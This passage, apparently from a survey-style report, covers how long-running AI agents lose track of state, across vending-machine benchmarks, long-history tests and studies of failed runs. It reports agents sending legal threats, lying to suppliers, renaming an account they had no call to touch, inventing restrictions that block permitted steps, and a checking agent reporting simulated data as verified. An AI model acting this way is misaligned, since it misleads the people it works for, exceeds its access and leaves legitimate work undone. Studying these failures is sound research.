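Sinha and colleagues' running sum comes close to the ideal, but few real jobs are so simple, and more realistic tests are less controlled. METR's tasks, for instance, differ in much more than length. The best-known early examples of very long runs were public livestreams in 2025 in which Claude and Gemini played Pokémon games for hundreds of hours, sometimes searching the same places repeatedly. The livestreams drew attention to the problem but were poor comparisons because the models used different harnesses.

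### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a job in which every step is easy and the main difficulty is the length. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email and waits a few days for them to arrive. On the first agent's instructions, a second agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, variety, weather and the day of the week.

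A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and one person who played for five hours made $844. However, Sonnet's worst run sold nothing, and on average every model stopped selling before its run ended.

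Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error message, because the delivery was not due until later that day. The agent only had to wait and check the storeroom again, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

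They then acted in different ways. In one run, Sonnet misremembered the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. After a similar mistake about a delivery, o3-mini started typing the names of its tools as ordinary text and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

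A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. These agents' main weakness was therefore in correcting their mistakes. A wrong assumption about one delivery would have cost only a day's sales if the agent had checked the storeroom the next morning.

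Net worth only partly reflects how well an agent keeps track, because it also depends on prices, product choice and how many days the agent gets through. The human player was still selling when the session ended but made less than half of Sonnet's average, partly because five hours of play covered only 67 simulated days. The day sales stop is a better sign that an agent has lost track, though an agent can also stop selling because it never managed to order anything.

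### Did the breakdowns come from a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
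| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |

They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates, and suggest that the breakdowns do not come from memory limits. This is weak support because the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns either, because a model that does little each day will take more simulated days to fill its memory and probably more days to get into trouble, whatever the cause.

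A full memory could also harm an agent by confusing it with a long input or by losing messages it needs. If long inputs confuse the model, performance should get worse while the input is growing and then level off. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input stopped growing, which is evidence against this explanation. Once the memory is full, the harness drops the oldest messages, so the agent can lose an important fact at any time from then on. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, which is consistent with lost messages being the cause.

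The records of the runs are better evidence than the averages. In the typical breakdown, the agent misread an email from a few days earlier. That email was almost certainly still in its input, so a larger memory would not have helped. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. They are therefore probably right that too little memory did not cause the breakdowns they describe, although other runs may have failed because a fact had dropped out of the input.

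### A simulated year

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced this test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark, adds that the agent sees at most 69,000 tokens at a time and that the simulation charges it $100 per million tokens of output. Thinking for longer or checking stock more often therefore costs the agent money.

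Several models from the second half of 2026 have taken this test. Most of the scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a mid-November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
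| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

The best agents no longer seem to collapse. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The spread between runs is consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of $1,074, or 7%. If one of its five or six runs had ended with nothing, the margin would be at least 20% of the average, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

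Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by a research group that collects benchmark results, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best model's result. The estimate is a calculation, not an actual player's score. Since the best agents stay active for the whole year, most of this gap probably comes from how well they do business. The other trait Andon Labs finds in the top models is buying at good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

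Many things affect the score, as Claude Fable 5.2's result shows. According to 新智元, it placed only small orders and so missed wholesale discounts, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods because it haggled poorly, and had trouble remembering things. It also recognised that it was being tested and recalled details of the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. Andon Labs says the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score.

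Smaller tracking errors are still common in strong models. Andon Labs remarks that models "misremember prices all the time", so it calls a false statement to a supplier a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's input at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. It needed to know the correct prices to do this, so a tester who judged its tracking by its emails would have wrongly counted several errors.

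Andon Labs' latest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents invent businesses and run them with real money. All 15 businesses on its page have lost money, and none has made more than four sales. An agent with so few sales has little to keep track of, so the obstacle here is probably finding more customers.

### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent more to keep track of by putting it in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines share one warehouse and stand in places with different customers, such as factories, offices and residential areas. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach the warehouse, and sending someone to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based the demand for each product on six months of real sales records.

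They compared five models from the second half of 2026 with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, takes account of stock and outstanding orders, and refills the machines once a week. It ended with 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat it easily with an average of 309,000, but the other four did not:

| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Tool calls per run |
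|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 |

An agent in this test can look up its stock of every product in every machine at any time, and can write its own database queries, so it doesn't have to remember how much it has. But it can still lose track if it doesn't check. In one run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and tried to send goods to seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse had too little of the particular products it wanted. In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. The last order added 80 units of a product that hadn't sold in that period, when the warehouse already had 2,158.

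Other failures had less to do with tracking. DeepSeek's model paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. This looks more like a failure to learn on the job, since the agent had worked out the true state each time.

Shi and colleagues warn that these examples don't show how common each failure is. The scores can't show this either, because poor product choices also lower them. Every model chose a worse set of products than the program did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's set would have earned only half as much as a reference selection under the same conditions. That alone could explain much of its low result. But Sonnet's machines were also completely empty on a quarter of all days on average, often while suitable products sat in the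 warehouse. This may be a failure of tracking, planning or both. Shi and colleagues suggest that future experiments add an explicit check of the state, which would help distinguish tracking failures from planning failures.

The large gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the rest also makes it hard to generalize about current agents. Several of the others are cheaper models, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek's model.

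### Histories of up to four million tokens

In a business simulation, the agent's own decisions determine what it has to keep track of. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving models a generated history and asking questions about it. The histories come from a guessing game in which a simulated player tries to identify a hidden item by its attributes. After each wrong guess, the game reveals which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. The player can also use a search tool that lists the items with a given attribute.

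Suppose the player guesses item 84 and learns that its type is right but its weight is too high. Forty rounds later, another guess is too light. To work out which items are still possible, a model has to combine both facts with everything else the game has revealed. Fixed rules generate every history, so every question has a known correct answer. The histories range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, with 800 questions at each length.

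One version of the game uses Pokémon and their real attributes, so a model may be able to answer from what it learned in training. The other replaces all names and values with meaningless codes. On questions that require finding the items consistent with the entire history, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% right in the Pokémon version at shorter lengths. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Part of the apparent success in the Pokémon version must therefore have come from familiarity with Pokémon. Tests that use well-known material can easily overstate how well a model tracks state.

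Fang and colleagues also varied how the information was spread out. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the items that meet all the conditions, and a history consists of many short rounds, sometimes hundreds. In the verbose format, it returns a complete list for each condition, so there are fewer rounds with much more text in each. The total length can be the same in both. For each type of question, the researchers then calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and combine the evidence for one answer. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with histories of 128,000 tokens:

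| Format | Question is about | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback from the game | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback from the game | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Results of the search tool | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Results of the search tool | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The total length is the same in every row, so length alone can't explain why accuracy varies from 25% to 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of tokens needed, but that number measures how much text the model has to search, not how often the state changes.

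The first two rows come closest to showing how changes in state affect accuracy. Both concern the game's feedback, but the concise history has far more rounds, and accuracy on it is 21 percentage points lower. Fang and colleagues conclude that models are better at skipping a large block of irrelevant text than at keeping a state correct over hundreds of rounds. This is plausible, but the number of tokens needed also rises almost fourfold between the two rows. A test that separates the two effects would hold that number constant and vary only the number of updates in the evidence.

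Scores fell as histories grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, and at 1 million they averaged below 40 and below 30 out of 100, respectively. Grok 4.1 held up best, staying above 50 even at 2 million tokens. These are all 2025 models, and GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. Written reasoning made a large difference in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, so models from late 2026 would probably do better.

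The researchers also gave the open model Qwen3-30B four memory systems. One was standard retrieval, which searches the history for passages related to the question and gives the model only those. The other three, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, organise the history into stored memories. At most lengths, the model did better when it read the history directly. MemoryOS had a slight lead at 32,000 tokens but lost it as the histories grew, and standard retrieval gave steady but lower scores.

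Fang and colleagues suggest that these systems failed because every clue in the game matters. A summary that keeps nine of ten clues may leave the model with the wrong set of possible items. The game is a severe test of memory because much of the history of a real job, such as the server migration, no longer matters once a step is complete. The systems also had trouble with the structured lists that search tools produce.

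AgentLongBench involves no planning, because the model never chooses an action. Questions about the game's feedback mostly test state tracking, while those about the tool's results depend heavily on finding details in long lists. The final question, about which items remain possible, also requires logical deduction. An agent at work could do the deduction with a few lines of code, so a score near zero on this question doesn't mean it would fail at the job.

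### Finding hidden rules

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to work out how the environment behaves. *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark that Luo, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this in three environments with hidden rules that the agent has to discover by experimenting. A standard run takes more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens on average, and the heaviest setting takes more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens.

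Agents consistently scored much lower than people, and scaling alone did not close the gap. The benchmark first appeared in September 2025, so these results predate the models of the second half of 2026. Even in 2025, 35,000 tokens fitted easily into a leading model's context window, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the failures in standard runs.

Luo and colleagues identified eight types of error and traced them to two main causes, a lack of basic abilities and what they call "in-context locking". The term suggests an agent that gets stuck in a pattern set earlier in its own history. This would resemble the self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues found, where a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

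The score in this kind of task depends partly on state tracking, because the agent has to remember what it has tried and which rules the results have excluded. It also depends on choosing informative experiments and thinking of the right rule, so an agent that kept a perfect record of 60 useless experiments would still fail. Asking the agent at intervals which rules it has excluded, and checking its answers against the log, would show how many failures began with a wrong record.

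## When long runs fail, how often is a wrong picture of the world the cause?

Benchmark scores can't show why a run failed, so several research groups have read the records of failed runs and assigned a cause to each. Their figures for how often a wrong picture of the world is the cause range from 2% to 75%, mainly because the groups count different things.

### One failure, three explanations

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University describe a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. There it changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed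 to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

People reading this record could reasonably blame any of three things:

- The agent lost a fact. It kept waiting for Alex as though it had no record of who had actually received the message.
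- The agent had the fact but didn't use it. Two of its observations showed evidence of the mistake, and it acted on neither.
- The agent knew enough and decided badly. It chose to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. Even if Alex had received the question, 81 turns is a long time to wait without trying anything else.

Losing a fact and failing to use it are both failures of state tracking, because the agent acts on a wrong picture of the world. Deciding badly with the right facts is a failure of judgement. The Villanova researchers trace the failure in this run to the decision to rename the account, but they also record that this decision led the agent to believe, falsely, that it had asked Alex.

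The counterfactual test for bottlenecks has a mixed result here. If someone had told the agent on every turn who had received its message, it would probably have written to the right person eventually, but it might still have renamed an account it should not have touched.

In other failures, the agent never had the fact because it assumed something it should have checked. Its picture of the world is wrong here too, but a better memory would not have helped. The studies classify these cases differently, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

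### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) study which causes of failure grow with task length in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count.

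The researchers lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by adding necessary steps, such as a permission check before changing a file. They lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini had solved the original web and operating-system tasks in a trial run, so the agent had the skill for the short versions.

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models, succeeded in 36% of 3,132 runs. Success fell steeply with length. On the robot tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 96% at the shortest length to 26%, 11% and then 4% at longer ones.

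The researchers then had a language model read the 1,995 failed runs and sort them into seven categories, which can overlap:

- planning errors, where steps are wrong, missing or in the wrong order
- environment errors, where something changes unexpectedly or the agent fails to notice whether it has changed
- instruction errors, where the instruction is unclear or the agent understands only part of it
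- false assumptions about the task or the environment
- memory limitations, where facts no longer fit in the context window
- "catastrophic forgetting", where an earlier constraint stops affecting what the agent does
- accumulated errors, where later steps build on an early mistake

Planning errors were the largest category for both models, and memory limitations mattered far more for GPT-5-mini than for Claude:

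| Share of failed runs | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Memory limitations | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Forgetting and false assumptions together | 2.5% | 4.4% |

The HORIZON researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but the shares they report pool tasks of all lengths, so they can't show such a shift. They also call forgetting a dominant bottleneck, although by these figures it accounts for less than 5% of either model's failures. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One chart puts memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions together at 27.5% of failures, but the shares above imply about 15%. Another chart's caption attributes those shares to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

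The large share of planning errors also depends on how the tasks work. In the robot tasks, the agent writes its entire plan before the simulator runs it, so it cannot observe anything along the way. The 95% share of failures classed as planning errors there is therefore unsurprising. But some of these plans fail because of poor tracking. In one, the agent tells an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm is still holding the first, because it did not keep track of how its earlier steps would affect the gripper.

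Environment errors, which make up 32.5% of Claude's failures, also include some tracking failures, such as when an agent misses an error message and carries on after a command has failed. If all environment errors count as a wrong picture of the world, along with memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions, Claude's share rises from 2% to 39%. That overestimates the share, since some environment errors are only slow pages and network faults.

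Claude's shares add up to only about 102%, so the judge must have given nearly every run a single label. If an agent forgot a rule and then made a plan that broke it, the run would count under forgetting or planning, but not both, and the label would not show that one problem led to the other.

The label given to a failed run can leave out much of what went wrong. In one web run, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, and wrote that it would report it after opening the video games category. It then kept leaving the relevant page until it reached the limit of 60 steps. The researchers present this as a case of accumulated errors, but it is also a clear example of an agent failing to use a fact it had already found.

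### Can a language model tell what went wrong?

To check HORIZON's judge, two people labelled 40 of the failed runs. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with one of them more closely, at 0.84, than they agreed with each other. It may have picked up that person's way of resolving doubtful cases. Forty runs are also too few to test the rare categories. If forgetting causes 3% of failures, 40 runs would contain about one example.

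Even high agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a judge has found the cause of a failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, test this by checking whether a simple predictor can guess the human label from only part of the record, such as the text of one step or the positions of the steps. In one of their examples, an agent announces that a book is ready to be put in place, though an earlier step had reported that the book was missing. A judge can recognise this error only by comparing the two steps. If the predictor finds the right label without comparing them, a judge's high score is no evidence that the judge compared them. This matters especially for state tracking, because a tracking error usually shows up as a contradiction between steps that may be far apart.

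### Mistakes that start early

The Villanova researchers examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. They had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure to its earliest cause. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the "task and knowledge state", which is the source of the 75% figure. That category is very broad and includes goals and plans as well as evidence, summaries and memory.

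In another breakdown of the same runs, however, the failure began with a wrong decision made on adequate information in 42% of cases. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. Only 11% began with an agent misreading or dropping something it had observed, which is the clearest kind of tracking error.

The study found that agents usually failed to act on evidence that contradicted their errors. In 68 runs, or 72%, the record contained such evidence before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. One agent, whose job was to check the others' work, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In total, agents took no action on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs, or 88%.

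When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused it. None of the responses in these runs completely removed the error.

This suggests that unused facts are a bigger problem than lost ones. But the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that noticed the evidence and corrected its mistake would often have succeeded, and its run would not be in the sample.

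*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025, in three harnesses. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in both groups, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. Some of this gap is inevitable, since a run with a serious error can hardly succeed unless the agent addresses it. Still, making mistakes did not by itself separate the failures from the successes, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent repaired.

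For each failed run, the researchers also identified the decisive error, the one that determined the outcome, and its cause:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable strategy badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
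| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues group five of these causes as "epistemic" errors, meaning mistakes the agent could have avoided using information that was already available. These errors account for 57.9% of failures, compared with 32.8% for a lack of knowledge or ability. They were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness. The table doesn't distinguish facts the agent lost from facts it failed to use, because it counts forgetting a requirement and ignoring one in the same row.

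The most common cause is an unchecked assumption, which usually involves no forgetting. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. On step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without an error message and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and discovered the problem only on step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. The Vending-Bench agents made a similar mistake about their deliveries.

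In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7 of 27, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In the Villanova study, the median failure began 18% of the way through the run. An agent has very little to forget by step 7, so neither result fits the idea that agents fail mainly because their memory fills up.

This may not hold for work that lasts for days. Both studies trace a failure back to where it started, which favours early steps. The runs were also short. Median lengths in the Villanova study's two main groups were 33 and 9 steps, and 92 of the 95 runs changed nothing in any shared or outside system. An agent that spends 400 turns on a server migration has many more chances to lose track of something late in the run.

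The length of a run may be a poor guide to whether an agent has lost track. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which found that longer runs failed more often overall but less often once task difficulty was taken into account. When tasks are equally hard, a longer run may be a sign that the agent was gathering information and checking its work.

The labels in the coding study are probably the most reliable. A language model drafted them, then two people reviewed every failed run and agreed on the causes with a kappa of 0.83. But both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have made them agree more often.

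The Villanova study had no human check of this kind, only a comparison of its results with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs overall, but in only 45% of the longer ones. The human labels are also imperfect. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in the original collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In all but one of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers still blamed one of the agents, usually not the coordinator.

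### Failures with the facts in plain view

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could separate lost facts from unused ones more directly, because it kept copies of the text the models received. It also tested much newer models. Each agent works as a personal assistant for 60 simulated days and has to discover 24 problems without being told what they are. In one, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has issued a receipt for it. The agent has to notice the conflict, get any permission it needs and act before a deadline.

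Six systems went through eight such worlds three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved the most problems, 62%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48%. Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max solved 36% each, Gemini 3.1 Pro 31% and Grok 4.6 24%. Astra ran in a different harness from the others, which may explain part of its lead. The harness for the other five started a new conversation every day and carried over the agent's notes, its reminders and any feedback.

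The researchers had the necessary inputs for 1,295 failures by these five systems. In 460 of them (35.5%), the model's input still contained all the key facts at the last point when the model could have acted in time. Excluding cases with any doubtful scoring lowers this to 33.7%.

A rough calculation shows how often facts were lost. Across all three rounds, these five systems obtained the key facts in time in 49.5% of their failures. If the same was true of the failures with saved inputs, they divide up like this:

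| What happened to the key facts | Approximate share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent never obtained them all in time | 50% |
| It obtained them, but they were missing from its last useful input | 14% |
| They were still in its last useful input | 36% |

Failures caused by lost facts are the smallest group, even in a test where the conversation restarts every day. The largest group partly reflects the rules of the simulation, since each world contains about 70 records but an agent may inspect only 46 of them directly. The agent can get around this limit with a separate tool that compares two records. In a sample of 80 failures, the agent lacked key facts in 35, and in 15 of these it could still have obtained them with the comparison tool. In five of those 15, the agent had already used this workaround for something else.

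An agent can also have all the facts and fail to act on them. In one run, Gemini noticed that an inspection and a pickup were due at overlapping times. It tried to ask for clarification on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available again, and Gemini's input still included both times, but it never followed up and the deadline passed on day 22. We could say that Gemini failed to track the change in the contact's availability, or that it made a bad decision about what to do next.

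In another run, Qwen's good memory made things worse by preserving a mistake. On day 19, its request about a rent review was rejected. Qwen guessed that a further record was missing and saved a note to try again once that record arrived. Five days later it reported that it had not retried because the record had not come, but the rejection had never required one.

Zhang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of 1,936 failures, and human reviewers checked every label against the record of the run. Missing or unconnected information accounted for 30.2%, failure to take or adjust an available action for 21.3%, and restrictions that the agent had invented, like Qwen's, for 18.9%. Clear errors about the state, such as relying on a wrong date or an outdated judgement, accounted for 6.4%. Another 2.0% were errors in carrying out an action, and for 21.3% the evidence was insufficient.

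The systems also differed in how often they solved the problems they had identified. Of the 275 problems that both Astra and DeepSeek correctly identified in time, Astra solved 262 and DeepSeek solved 207. Some tracking errors did no lasting damage. In 69 cases, agents tried to repeat an operation they had already completed, and 40 of these cases still counted as successes.

### Narrow and broad counts

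For each study, we can count only the category closest to a plain loss or misreading of the state, or we can count every category that might involve a wrong picture of the world:

| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, GPT-5-mini | 18% (memory limitations) | up to 35% (everything except planning errors) |
| HORIZON, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2% (memory limitations) | 39% (also forgetting, false assumptions and environment errors) |
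| Villanova study | 11% (misread or dropped observations) | 75% (all task and knowledge state) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15% (requirements ignored or forgotten) | 58% (all epistemic errors) |
| OptionWorld | 6% (errors about the state) | 55% (also missing information and invented restrictions) |

The narrow counts are probably too low because each leaves out failures that began with an unchecked assumption or an unnoticed change. The broad counts are too high because they include bad plans, fabrications and ordinary bad decisions. A wrong picture of the world plausibly contributes to between a third and a half of these failures, but outright forgetting seems to cause well under a fifth.

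As in the toy model, even an accurate count of this kind would overstate how many runs better tracking could have saved. In 34 of the 95 Villanova runs, an independent error also contributed to the failure.

### Correcting the picture and trying again

A more direct method is to correct the agent's picture of the world partway through a failed run and let it continue. The Villanova researchers estimated that going back to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs, but they didn't rerun any of them.

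Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They took three saved states from failed Gemini runs, supplied the facts the agent lacked without advising it how to use them, and continued each run three times. For two of the states, all three continuations succeeded, compared with none when the run continued unchanged. When the researchers presented the same facts in a rearranged table, two of the three continuations succeeded for each of those two states. Most results for the third state were too ambiguous to score.

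Agents that had failed to act were harder to correct. The researchers chose two such cases, one from Gemini and one from DeepSeek, and reminded the agent to consider following up, retrying or trying another permitted approach. In each case, the agent then took a suitable action in one of three continuations, but it took none after a more general reminder. With the specific reminder, the agent solved the problem in time in only one of the six continuations.

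The largest effect came from correcting a false note. The researchers gave Qwen3-Max, an older model than the one in the main test, a note that wrongly forbade it to contact somebody. The model made the permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 attempts. When the note correctly distinguished asking a question from making a commitment, the model made the inquiry in all 60. A single wrong line in an agent's notes can therefore stop it from taking a permitted step. But the researchers wrote the false note, and they measured only whether the agent made the inquiry, not whether it finished the job.

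These experiments come close to the counterfactual test, but the researchers picked cases that seemed to suit each kind of help. A full test would take a random sample of failures and keep the agent's picture of the world correct until the end of each run.

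## How far do memory and summaries solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues rescued some failed runs by supplying the missing facts themselves, which works only if a person knows those facts. In products for long-running agents, the harness needs to keep the agent's information about the world correct automatically. Developers have several ways to do this, and most products combine them.

### Larger context windows

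The most obvious remedy is a context window large enough to hold the whole run. The migrating agent could then read Monday's commands on Friday instead of relying on a summary.

However, models use long inputs less well than short ones. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context window fills up. The decline is gradual and is slower in some models than in others. Anthropic gives two causes. A transformer relates every token to every other, so an input 20 times as long contains 400 times as many pairs. Training data also contain more short texts than long ones, so models get less practice with connections across a very long input.

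Newer models find details in long inputs more reliably, but finding a detail doesn't establish whether it is still current. After the password change on Wednesday, the migrating agent's context window might contain 30 commands that used the old password and one message with the new one. All 31 are accurate records, so the model still has to work out on every turn which password is valid now.

### Compaction

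When a Claude Code conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness sends the history to the model and asks for a summary. The summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out redundant tool output. The model then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A milder technique, tool-result clearing, removes old tool output but keeps the record of the tool calls. Anthropic recommends it for results that the agent can fetch again.

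OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction. In internal tests, the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. Compaction is now a standard feature for developers using OpenAI's models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer sets a threshold, and OpenAI's server compacts the conversation whenever it grows past it.

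Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report* describes a customer's test of compaction with GPT-5.4. The conversation grew to about 225,000 tokens, was compacted to about 160,000, then grew again, and could continue this way indefinitely. In the company's earlier test without compaction, a conversation with a smaller model failed on turn 7, at about 272,000 tokens. A full context window therefore no longer has to end a run, but these results don't show how much information the summaries lost.

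Outsiders can't easily check the summary, either, because OpenAI encrypts it and doesn't intend people to read it. A tester can still ask the agent questions or watch what it does, but can't compare the summary line by line with the true state.

### What repeated summaries lose

Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

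If each summary keeps a given fact with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the fact survives n summaries with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 67% for 20 summaries and 39% for 47, the number of context resets in Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day run. If a decision depends on ten such facts, the chance that all ten survive 20 summaries is below 2%.

Facts also go out of date. Suppose that between one summary and the next, each fact has a 3% chance of changing without the agent seeing it. Then even a perfect summary, which loses nothing, would be right about only 54% of the facts after 20 rounds. The table combines the two problems:

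| Summaries since the agent last checked | Fact still in the summary | Fact in the summary and still true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 78% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% |
| 47 | 39% | 9% |

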